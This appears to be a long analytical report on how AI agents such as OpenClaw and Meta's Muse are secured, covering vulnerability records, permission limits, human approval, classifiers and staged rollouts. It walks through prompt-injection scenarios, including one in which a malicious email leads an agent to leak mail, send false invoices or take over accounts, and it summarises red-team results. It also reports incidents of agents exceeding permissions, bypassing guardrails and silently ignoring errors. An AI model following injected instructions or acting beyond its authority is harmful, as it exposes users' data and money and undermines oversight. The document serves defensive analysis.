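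Many reports are also wrong. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 labeled critical when submitted, it published 14. Steinberger complains that some reports showed only that the agent can run commands, which it is meant to do. He is probably right about most of them, but the project judges reports by its own rules about whom an agent should trust, so its total depends partly on what it considers a flaw.

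Two hypothetical products show how misleading the raw count can be. Hundreds of researchers examine Heron, a popular open-source agent, while few people have examined Wren, an obscure one.

| Over one year | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs | 400 | 40 |
| Serious CVEs | 20 | 5 |
| Average days from disclosure until an installation has the fix | 10 | 90 |
| Installations that a stranger can reach under the default settings | 5% | 80% |
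| Days of reachable serious flaws per installation | 10 | 360 |

The last row multiplies the three above it, counting a day with two flaws as two days. The result is 10 days for Heron (20 flaws × 10 days × 5%) and 360 for Wren (5 × 90 × 80%). Wren has a tenth of the CVEs, but its average user is 36 times as exposed, and it probably has more undiscovered flaws.

Heron would be the safer choice for one person, but a regulator might still deal with it first because it could be the larger problem for a country. If Heron had a million installations and Wren had 10,000, Heron's users would together face 10 million such days and Wren's 3.6 million.

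Raw CVE counts are an even worse way to compare OpenClaw with a hosted agent such as Muse, because flaws that a hosting company fixes on its own servers often don't get a CVE.

### Better measures of OpenClaw's record

OpenClaw has been fairly quick to fix security flaws. It says it shipped 106 releases in 230 days before version 2.0, most of them a day or two apart. One of its worst early flaws let an attacker take over an agent if the user clicked a malicious link, and the project released a fix on 29 January, just as the software was becoming famous. But it released nothing in the nearly seven weeks before version 2.0 came out on 30 August.

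Published dates give only a rough idea of how quickly developers fix flaws, because they often leave out when the developer first learned of a flaw. *X.js* (2026) studied four classes of flaw in packages for Node.js, the system on which OpenClaw runs. In 2026, 90% of the patches came out within the 30 days before the public notice. That suggests researchers and developers coordinated their announcements, but a developer could have had a report for months before releasing a patch. The dates also don't show whether a patch works. In 94 cases the original attack still succeeded against the version listed as fixed, though some of those listings may have named the wrong version.

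A fix protects only the people who install it, and OpenClaw's record on installation is much worse. In February, SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies exposed to the internet and judged 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. HEAL Security, citing the same firm's data, says that 78% were still running versions from before the January fix. These figures don't fully agree, since every older version should have been vulnerable, but by either figure most owners of exposed copies had not updated. Some may have updated later, since the fix was only weeks old.

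The number of exposed copies has grown since then. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted more than 21,000 on 31 January, and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), a summary of an October news report on Censys data, gives over 54,000. Censys cautions that an exposed system is not necessarily vulnerable.

OpenClaw's owners may be no more careless than other people who run software on their own machines. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, reports Censys figures for n8n, a tool that connects AI models to services such as Slack and stores the passwords for them. Of the exposed n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% had at least one critical flaw. Many people evidently don't update such software once it works. Developers can foresee this, which is a reason to count late updates as part of the risk of a release, however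 quickly the patch appeared.

If the same type of flaw keeps returning, the developer may be fixing each instance without fixing the cause. *X.js* counted a recurrence when a package had a new flaw of a class that an earlier patch had already addressed. By that definition, 50 of OpenClaw's 56 advisories in 2026 (89%) were recurrences, compared with 34% among all other packages. The median gap since the previous flaw of the same class was 11 days in AI agents and tools and 2.8 years in other libraries.

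Recurrence isn't proof of carelessness, because the new flaw may be in different code, and many researchers searching at once would also produce short gaps. But two other studies suggest that OpenClaw had deeper faults. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute much of a group of 77 advisories to the mistaken assumption that OpenClaw could determine whether a command was safe by examining its text. The same command can be written in many ways, so each repair left other ways to get around the check. They also found that each part of the program made its own decisions about trust, so fixing one part did little for the rest.

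Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether new flaws resembled old ones. They wrote search rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tried them on 217 later ones. The rules raised the share of later flaws caught by one standard code scanner from 22% to 67%, and by another from 14% to 75%. Someone who had studied the early flaws could therefore have found most of the later ones, although the rules also raised many false alarms that a person would have had to sort through.

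Default settings have improved less than patching has. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, notes that version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default. The new store for passwords and keys did not encrypt them on disk. These choices matter more than most individual CVEs because few people change default settings.

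Severity per installation is the measure closest to actual harm, but nobody can calculate it for OpenClaw because users don't register their copies. Adding up the ratings of separate flaws would also miss the danger of combining them. Suwansathit and colleagues found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that an attacker could combine to take over the host computer without logging in.

### Is an experimental label enough?

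Steinberger says in OpenClaw's defence that it began as an experiment and was never presented as anything safer. Its documentation says that no setup is "perfectly secure", as the security company Penligent notes, and tells users that each agent is meant for one trusted person. He argues that if someone shares an agent with people she doesn't trust, those people get the agent's access by design. He says that most of the hardening addressed threats to shared agents that most users never face, and that the project sometimes removed features for everyone to address them. He thinks OpenClaw became safer quickly because so many people could inspect it.

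An outside audit gives him some support. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises OpenClaw's account, published in September, of a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The review confirmed 24 flaws, of which two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, with none critical. The project had repaired everything it could act on. The result is encouraging but not fully independent, because the review was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. The auditors also found that OpenClaw sometimes checked one thing and then acted on another, which is a familiar problem.

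A label protects only people who read it, understand it and can act on it. Li and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's great achievement was to make agents usable by people without technical skills, and that the same design choices caused its most serious vulnerabilities. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, would not run such an agent without isolating it first, but thinks a lot of people just start it on their laptops. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) sorts the dangers into seven categories, starting with insecure defaults and excessive privileges. Someone who needs that guide is unlikely to notice that a sandbox is off. A label also doesn't protect the user's friends and colleagues, whose messages the agent can read.

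The defence seems reasonable for November 2025, when a hobbyist published some code for other enthusiasts and could not have known how many people would want it. It was much weaker by August 2026. By then Steinberger himself had written that companies ran OpenClaw in production, and version 2.0 had made installation easier by postponing the complicated settings. That version also introduced shared sessions, in which several people use one agent, and this is hard to reconcile with the rule of one trusted person per agent. Developers who encourage ordinary users to install an agent can no longer rely on a warning meant for experts, at least where a safer default was available.

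### Attack tests before release

This kind of record builds up only once people are using the agent. Before release, a developer can hire people to attack it and measure how often they succeed. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) applied 205 test attacks to agents built on OpenClaw's design, and about 55% succeeded against one called QClaw. Some of the attacks sought only information that would help with a later break-in, such as software versions and account names, so the percentage mixes small leaks with more serious failures. The set of attacks was also fixed, so the test leaves out attackers who change their approach when it fails.

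Contests come closer to real conditions. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts, and over 60,000 (about 3%) made an agent break its rules, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. This low success rate offers little protection because an attacker can easily keep sending emails. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

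Developers have since replaced the models in that contest, so its percentages don't describe the agents on sale in December 2026. But the gap between the results after one attempt and after a hundred is a reason to distrust any prompt-injection score reported without the number of attempts. Such scores also don't measure how much damage the agent's permissions would allow.

An agent's settings also affect the results of a security test. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and got them to fail badly. Steinberger objects that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access to the machine, so the results did not describe what users get when they install OpenClaw. His objection is fair, and it applies equally to a developer that tests its agent with every safeguard on and then ships it with some off.

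Attack tests also miss failures that need no attacker, such as the deletion of Summer Yue's email. Even a good result for OpenClaw is of limited use, because users choose the model themselves. A copy that resists an attack could fail to resist the same attack after its owner switches to a different model.

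## How should an agent's permissions be limited at release?

Attackers can hijack nearly any agent that reads text from strangers, so before a release the developer has to decide how much damage a hijacked agent's permissions would let it do. Each permission has three parts: a system, an action and a condition. For example, permission to send email from a mailbox at any time is far more dangerous than permission to send it only after the user approves.

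A login usually determines which system an agent can enter and sometimes what it can do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A login rarely sets the conditions under which the agent may act. Someone has to write those separately, so they are the easiest part to leave out.

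### One malicious email

Suppose a freelance designer lets an agent handle her email, and the agent follows hidden instructions in a message from an attacker. The damage depends on what she has allowed the agent to do.

| The agent may | Worst result of the email | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent tells her that a supplier has changed its bank details, and she pays the attacker herself | Yes, until she pays |
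| Read and draft | A draft reply to a client contains the attacker's bank details, and she sends it without noticing | Yes, until she sends it |
| Read, send and pay | The agent forwards her private mail to the attacker, sends false invoices to her clients and empties her account | She can't recall the mail or the invoices, though her bank may recover some of the money |

In the first two cases the attack succeeds only if the designer also makes a mistake, but in the third it can succeed without any action by her. Permission to send email can also expose accounts that she never connected to the agent, because a mailbox can be used to reset their passwords. For example, the attacker could ask her online shop to reset her password, have the agent forward the code, and use it to take over her account there.

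The first row also holds only if the agent has no other way to contact the outside world. If it can open web pages, it can copy a private email into the address of a page on the attacker's site, and the site will record the email.

Conditions can make the third agent much safer without taking away its abilities. She could let it write only to people she has written to before and spend at most $50 a day. The attacker could then no longer make the agent send her mail straight to him, and if she took a week to notice the theft, he could steal at most $350. The cap has to cover the day's total, because with a limit of $50 per payment, a hijacked agent could still spend $5,000 in a hundred payments. Her clients could still receive false invoices, so she might also require approval for any message that mentions bank details.

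### Controls outside the model

A condition works only as well as it is enforced. IMDA's OpenClaw case study recommends several controls that work even if the model makes a mistake. The easiest way to understand them is to trace a single task, such as paying the designer's $40 software bill.

The agent first logs in under its own account, not the user's. The records then show which actions were the agent's, and the user can close the agent's account without losing access to her own.

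The agent doesn't hold the password or payment key. It sends its request with a placeholder, and an intermediary program fetches the real credential from a secure store, inserts it and passes the request on. IMDA wants these credentials to grant as little access as possible, expire quickly and stop working after use. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy a credential it never held, but can still make the agent send requests that use the credential.

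The intermediary therefore also checks where each request is going. It can refuse unfamiliar sites, limit the number of requests and inspect their contents. This filter is weakest when the attacker uses a service the agent needs, such as email. The payment service then applies the spending cap and should refuse any payment above it, even if the agent reports that the user agreed.

Throughout, the agent runs on a separate device or rented cloud machine, away from the designer's other files. IMDA warns that a basic software container may not be enough, because containers share parts of the host computer's operating system and programs can escape from them. Even perfect isolation would protect only the machine, not the online accounts the agent is logged into.

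Finally, the system logs the payment, and the user can stop the agent at any point. By default, OpenClaw saves its log in a temporary folder that is cleared whenever the computer restarts, so IMDA tells users to move it. IMDA also wants the log, the network rules and the stop control kept where the agent cannot change them. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to stop her agent, and a stop control that the agent could switch off would be even worse.

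*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends checking an agent's authority at every request and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May. It describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

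Controls can also fail without users noticing. IMDA advises users to test them by asking the agent to do forbidden things, since another setting on the same computer may have disabled a network rule. After a break-in, users should rebuild the agent from a clean copy, because a restart may leave the attacker's changes in place.

Few households could set up all these controls. A company that hosts an agent can build them once for every customer, so it has much less excuse for releasing the agent without them.

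### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test, which developers can apply before they write any detailed conditions. It starts from the premise that nobody can yet reliably detect prompt injection. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should therefore have no more than two of these three properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input, such as emails from strangers.
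- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An attacker can steal data through an email agent only if a malicious email reaches the agent, the agent can read something worth stealing, and the agent can send it out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. In Meta's example, the developer could let the agent read only messages from trusted senders, run it on a test mailbox with nothing private in it, or have a person approve each message to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient. If a task requires the agent to read untrusted messages, access private data and send messages freely, the agent has to work under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

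The rule permits many useful agents. A research agent can browse any website and fill in forms if its browser isn't logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's live systems if it reads only material from known authors. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

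But the rule excludes much of what people want from a personal agent. An inbox contains both untrusted text and private data, so an email agent has A and B as soon as it opens one. It then cannot answer a stranger's question overnight unless someone approves the reply. The traveller's rebooking agent would also need approval, because it reads the airline's messages, looks at her calendar and buys a ticket. Meta's own travel assistant asks for confirmation before every reservation or payment and doesn't visit web addresses it has composed itself. Meta admits that the rule suits background tasks badly, since asking for approval would defeat their purpose, and says it is researching whether a second AI could supervise instead.

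Removing a property can also be difficult. Limiting an agent to messages from trusted friends may not keep out untrusted input, because a friend may forward a malicious message or an attacker may take over the friend's account. The rule also applies to each session separately. An agent with long-term memory, such as OpenClaw, can pick up a planted instruction from a stranger's email in one session and carry it into a later session in which it has access to a bank account. Developers would have to treat that memory as untrusted input as well.

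The rule also doesn't measure how much harm each property allows. Adding an event to a calendar and sending $10,000 both count as C. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions has at most B and C, so the rule would permit it even if it could delete all her files by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own errors or replace least privilege.

The Rule of Two is still valuable because an outsider can apply it without knowing how likely an attack is. Critics can also hold Meta to it, since Meta chose the rule for itself. If Muse reads strangers' messages, sees private data and acts on the result, the rule implies that something reliable should check the action first.

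### What Singapore and the cyber agencies recommend

Singapore has the most developed official guidance on permissions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to judge the impact of a possible error by what data the agent can reach, whether it can change that data or only read it, and how easily its actions can be reversed. Scheduling a meeting is easy to reverse, for instance, but emailing an outsider is not. The likelihood of an error depends on how complex the task is, how freely the agent plans its own steps and how much outside material it reads.

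Most of the duties fall on deployers. They should choose tasks that suit an agent, give it only the tools it needs, and make it follow a set procedure where one exists. Senior managers should decide which uses to permit, product teams should test the agent, and security teams should try to break it. When an employee delegates work to an agent, the agent should never get more authority than the employee has.

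The framework influences developers mainly through their customers. A deployer should check whether a product offers narrowly limited keys, a separate identity for each agent and a log of its actions. If it doesn't, the deployer should choose another product or give the agent less to do. That could work well for a bank with a large contract to offer, but a consumer lacks that bargaining power.

Users have duties too, but the organisation has to tell them what the agent can do, what data it sees and what they are responsible for, so that they can carry out those duties. IMDA concedes that some of the necessary technology is missing. Existing identity systems are mostly designed for one person with fixed permissions, and they work poorly for an agent that serves several people or creates further agents to help it. Joshi and colleagues note that in the United States, too, the national standards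 body is still writing standards for agents.

IMDA's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it added practices and real cases on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automation too much.

The OpenClaw case study, published six days earlier, is much stricter. It advises individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and not to install it on their main computer. It also recommends running several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. This advice would remove much of OpenClaw's appeal, but it seems right for software with that security record. IMDA asks users to choose deliberately between safety and helpfulness, rather than let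 a default setting they overlooked decide it.

Both documents call for human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Summer Yue's deleted email shows why the surrounding system should enforce this approval instead of relying on an instruction to the model. A deletion tool that won't run without a signal from the user's own screen still blocks the deletion if the model loses the instruction or an attacker overrides it. IMDA suggests a test in which the user tells the agent to "clean up the folder". The agent should pause, show a preview and wait for approval. Testers should also deny approval to see what the agent does next, and repeat the test well into a long task.

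The six cyber agencies go further than Singapore, recommending that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions, including eliminating the repetitive task. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let several agents jointly approve moderately risky actions, but would require a human's approval as well for the riskiest. Joint approval by agents may offer less protection than it appears to, because similar models tend to fail together.

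Taken literally, the agencies' advice would exclude almost every personal agent, because a person's mailbox is highly sensitive. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a hijacked agent could cut off the power, and it would be too strict for households. It still matters for judging releases after May 2026, because developers could hardly claim that nobody had warned them about broad permissions.

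### When people approve everything

Human approval helps only if people read what they are approving. The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

These rates don't prove that users are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a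 session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, a second AI model that judges each action before the agent carries it out. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so keeping the human as a backup would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

The testers were working on other people's code and had nothing at stake, and people protecting their own bank accounts would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also designed the study and sells the product. But its records of real use suggest that many people have given up on reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, so the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no review at all.

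The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also withholds web pages and files, which might contain injected instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

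Results from other tests are more mixed. An earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as something the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked a later version, the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

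The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards. The test therefore shows that the models resisted these particular attacks, but it provides very little evidence about what the classifier added.

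Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

In October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would become the default in most Claude apps, but it has published figures only for Claude Code, and these may not apply to the other apps. Programmers keep old versions of their files and can often restore what an agent breaks, whereas a consumer usually can't take back an email. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

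People seem to pay attention to some questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably just disliked the plan, so the difference doesn't measure how well they notice danger, but it does suggest that an agent should ask rarely, about things that matter, and leave routine checks to software. IMDA likewise recommends short, clear requests and regular audits of whether approval still works. A company could run such an audit by occasionally planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, much as Anthropic did, and counting how many employees approve it.

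### When every step is allowed

Even a careful reviewer can miss harm that comes only from a combination of actions. Suppose the designer's agent may read her tax folder, because it helps with her accounts, and may email her clients. Both permissions are reasonable, but a malicious message could make the agent read her tax return and attach it to an email to a client without exceeding its permissions at any step.

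Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that rules should apply to the agent's whole path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Before each step, a program outside the agent would estimate the probability of a violation from four inputs:

probability of violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)

Ordinary access control does not use the second input. It could protect the tax return only by banning the agent from the folder or from email, and either ban would take away something useful to the designer. A path rule could say that once the agent has opened the tax folder, it may email only her accountant for the rest of the session. The agent could still email a client before opening the folder.

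Human approval has a similar weakness. A request to email a client may look harmless to the designer if she isn't shown what the agent read beforehand. Kaptein and colleagues add that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of innocent-looking steps. They would keep human approval but use the agent's earlier steps to decide when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer.

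Nobody could list every harmful sequence of tool uses, because an agent with 30 tools has 900 two-step sequences and 27,000 three-step ones. Tracking the data is more practical, for instance by marking a session as sensitive once the agent has opened a private file. The Rule of Two is a crude version of this idea, because it is based on everything an agent can access in a session. IMDA's framework recommends a related exercise called taint tracing, in which the deployer maps how untrusted data could move through the system.

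So far the case for path rules is mostly theoretical. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with the company Kyvvu. They acknowledge that estimating the risk accurately is an unsolved problem, and that blocking one path may lead an agent to take another that nobody anticipated. An error in the estimate would either allow harm or cause so many false alarms that approval fatigue would return.

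Other work suggests that checking every action doesn't have to be slow. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that compares each action with a set of written rules, and each check took less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine. If the check fails for any reason, the prototype refuses the action. It can also attach duties to a permission. For example, an agent may install software only if it notifies the head of security. But the prototype's rules don't depend on what the agent did earlier in the session, so the result doesn't show that path rules would be as fast.

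The problem gets harder with more than one agent. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank keeps its advisers and traders apart so that confidential news of a merger can't influence trades. An adviser's agent reads about a deal and gives a task to a trader's agent. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, but confidential information may have reached the traders. The bank runs both agents, so it could detect this by examining their paths together.

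When the agents belong to different organisations, nobody may be able to see the whole path. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents under one organisation from those that share agreed rules and those that meet on the open internet. The deployer can apply fewer of the necessary controls in the second setting than in the first, and fewer still in the third. A personal agent that haggles with an unfamiliar shop's agent is in the third setting. Its user can limit what it reveals, but her permissions can't control what the shop's agent does with that information.

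## What can a staged rollout prove?

Strict permissions limit how much harm one failure can do, but the developer still needs to know how often the agent will fail. In a staged rollout, the developer first releases the agent to a small group or with few permissions, then adds users or permissions step by step. Between stages, it decides whether to continue, change something or stop. The early users' experience is evidence about what will happen to later users, but much weaker evidence than it looks.

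### What a rollout plan has to settle

Suppose a company wants to offer the freelance designer's email agent to the public. It could begin with 1,000 volunteers who know the risks, and let the agent read mail and write drafts but send nothing. Reviewers would check the drafts and count those that reveal something private or follow a stranger's instructions. At the next stage, the agent could send email to people the user has written to before. It could spend money only at the last stage, up to $50 a day.

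The plan also needs a rule for when to stop the expansion, such as after a single successful attack, and a named person to apply it. The company should write the rule down before it sees any results, because a team that is eager to launch can explain away nearly any failure afterwards. For the same reason, that person's bonus should not depend on the number of users.

Many rollouts are staged for reasons other than safety. A company may admit people slowly because it is short of servers, charge a high price because the agent is expensive to run, or start in one country because it knows the law there. Each of these limits how many people a serious fault can hurt, and the company may well learn something in the meantime. But a company that is waiting for servers will admit the next group when they arrive, whatever it has learned. An outsider can check whether the stages depend on safety by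 asking what result would have kept the next group out.

### The rule of three

Suppose each task in a pilot independently has the same small probability p of causing harm. The probability that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). If the pilot causes no harm, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

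If 1,000 pilot users each do 30 tasks and none of the 30,000 tasks causes harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million users doing 30 tasks each would experience 30,000 harmful events across 300 million tasks. The true rate could be far lower, but a pilot of this size cannot rule out that much harm, even if it records none.

| Users in a pilot with no harm | Tasks | Upper bound on the rate | Harmful events that bound allows among 10 million users |
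|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| 1 million | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 |

The same arithmetic explains why several steps are better than one pilot followed by a full launch. If a stage of n tasks has no harmful events and the next stage has k times as many tasks, the upper bound on harmful events in the next stage is k × n × 3/n = 3k. For a tenfold expansion, the bound is therefore about 30, however large the stages are. For a jump from 1,000 users to 10 million, it is 30,000. Four tenfold steps reach the same size with a bound of about 30 at each step, as long as the developer stops when something goes wrong.

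Small pilots with strict rules can also hold back good products. Suppose the company requires evidence that the rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000, and the agent's true rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of that limit. The agent has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without harm. A single harmful event raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300, and the agent fails. Supporters of early release can fairly complain about this. The best answer is probably a larger pilot with harmless permissions, such as drafting without sending, so that the company can test the agent on many more tasks and the agent can still pass after a few errors.

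These bounds also assume that somebody notices every harmful event. If people notice only one in ten, a pilot with no reports has an upper bound of 30/n instead of 3/n. Agents can easily do harm that nobody notices for a while. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man whose Muse agent agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on an approval he had already given.

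### Why the tasks are not independent

One person's thirty tasks all use the same phone, connected accounts and settings. If those determine whether the agent does harm, the pilot has closer to 1,000 independent observations than 30,000, and the upper bound is 3 in every 1,000 users. Among 10 million users, up to 30,000 could then have agents that repeatedly do harm.

Attack tests have the same problem. If Trajectory Labs' 2,160 failed attacks on Claude were independent, they would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the attack success rate. But they were repeated runs of only 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the effective sample size is closer to 72 and the bound is about 4%.

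People who join a pilot also differ from later users. Volunteers and employees tend to know what an agent is, and they may notice odd behaviour sooner and keep their most sensitive accounts away from the agent. A developer could correct for this by recruiting a more typical group, including people who struggle with computers.

Attackers change their behaviour as an agent spreads. Few criminals would write an attack for an agent with 1,000 users, but many would for one with 10 million users and their credit cards. For example, hardly anyone would have written malware to exploit a pilot of Meta's Muse agent. According to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), the Apple security specialist Patrick Wardle warned that the access Muse needs could let malware on a user's computer invisibly hijack that person's "digital life", and advised people not to install Muse.

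An agent can therefore get through a pilot without causing harm even if it is very easy to attack. Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and one attack in nine succeeds. A pilot of 30,000 tasks would include about three attacks. There is a roughly 70% chance that all of them would fail, in which case the company would see no harm and could conclude that the agent resists attacks.

Paying people to attack the agent helps to fill this gap. Newman and Zeff report in Wired that Meta's human and AI red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, had tested the machines Muse runs on, as had outside researchers paid to report flaws through a private scheme. Meta then opened a public scheme that pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Payments that large are a serious incentive, and the flaws people report can show how an attacker might get in, but not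 how many attackers there will be.

Finally, the count of completed tasks restarts whenever the developer replaces the model. OpenAI says it updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attackers discovered a new class of prompt injection. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. It presumably made Atlas safer against those attacks, but people had done all their earlier tasks with a different model. If a pilot of 1,000 users does one task each a day and the developer replaces the model every week, no version completes more than 7,000 tasks, and the bound never falls below about 1 in 2,300.

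Restarting the count with every new version is probably too strict, since a new version usually shares most of the old one's behaviour. But nobody knows how much of the old evidence to keep. The developer can reduce the problem by repeating a fixed set of tests on every version and sending each update to a small share of users first. Without these steps, an update can give every user an untested model at once, even if the earlier version was rolled out carefully.

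### Muse from launch week to Britain

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported that it was initially available only to adults in the United States. Those adults could give it wide powers from the start. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it could send email, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate and pay through Stripe's payment service, Link. Users chose whether Muse could only read their mail or also send it, and Muse was supposed to ask them before it sent an email or bought anything. A separate agent called Sentinel checked whatever Muse tried to send to the internet. The rollout therefore restricted who could use Muse much more than what Muse could do.

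Safety affected the launch date. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Katie Paul of Reuters that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work let it "cross the threshold". An earlier version of the story, which the broadcaster NDTV carried as *Meta's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, adds that the threshold covered safety, security, privacy, model performance and other metrics. A delay of about five months is a serious disadvantage in a race with OpenAI, and accepting it counts in Meta's favour. But Shah described the threshold only in general terms, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether Muse was ready.

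Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that just before launch Meta fixed a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, and in a VM escape, a program breaks out of that machine. Meta found the flaw before the public could exploit it, but a company that finds such a basic flaw just before its deadline has less reason to believe it has found the rest.

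In the week of the launch, employees testing Muse were still reporting failures on Meta's internal message boards, according to Paul, who saw the posts. When one employee asked about the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling anyone. One employee praised Muse, which had been so useful for travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon.

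Meta did not respond to questions about those incidents. Shah replied in general terms that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe, secure and private as it could.

The reports continued after the launch. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since September. One employee had been chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts that weren't his. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she didn't remember connecting it. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or information the model had made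 up, and that Meta had already dealt with them.

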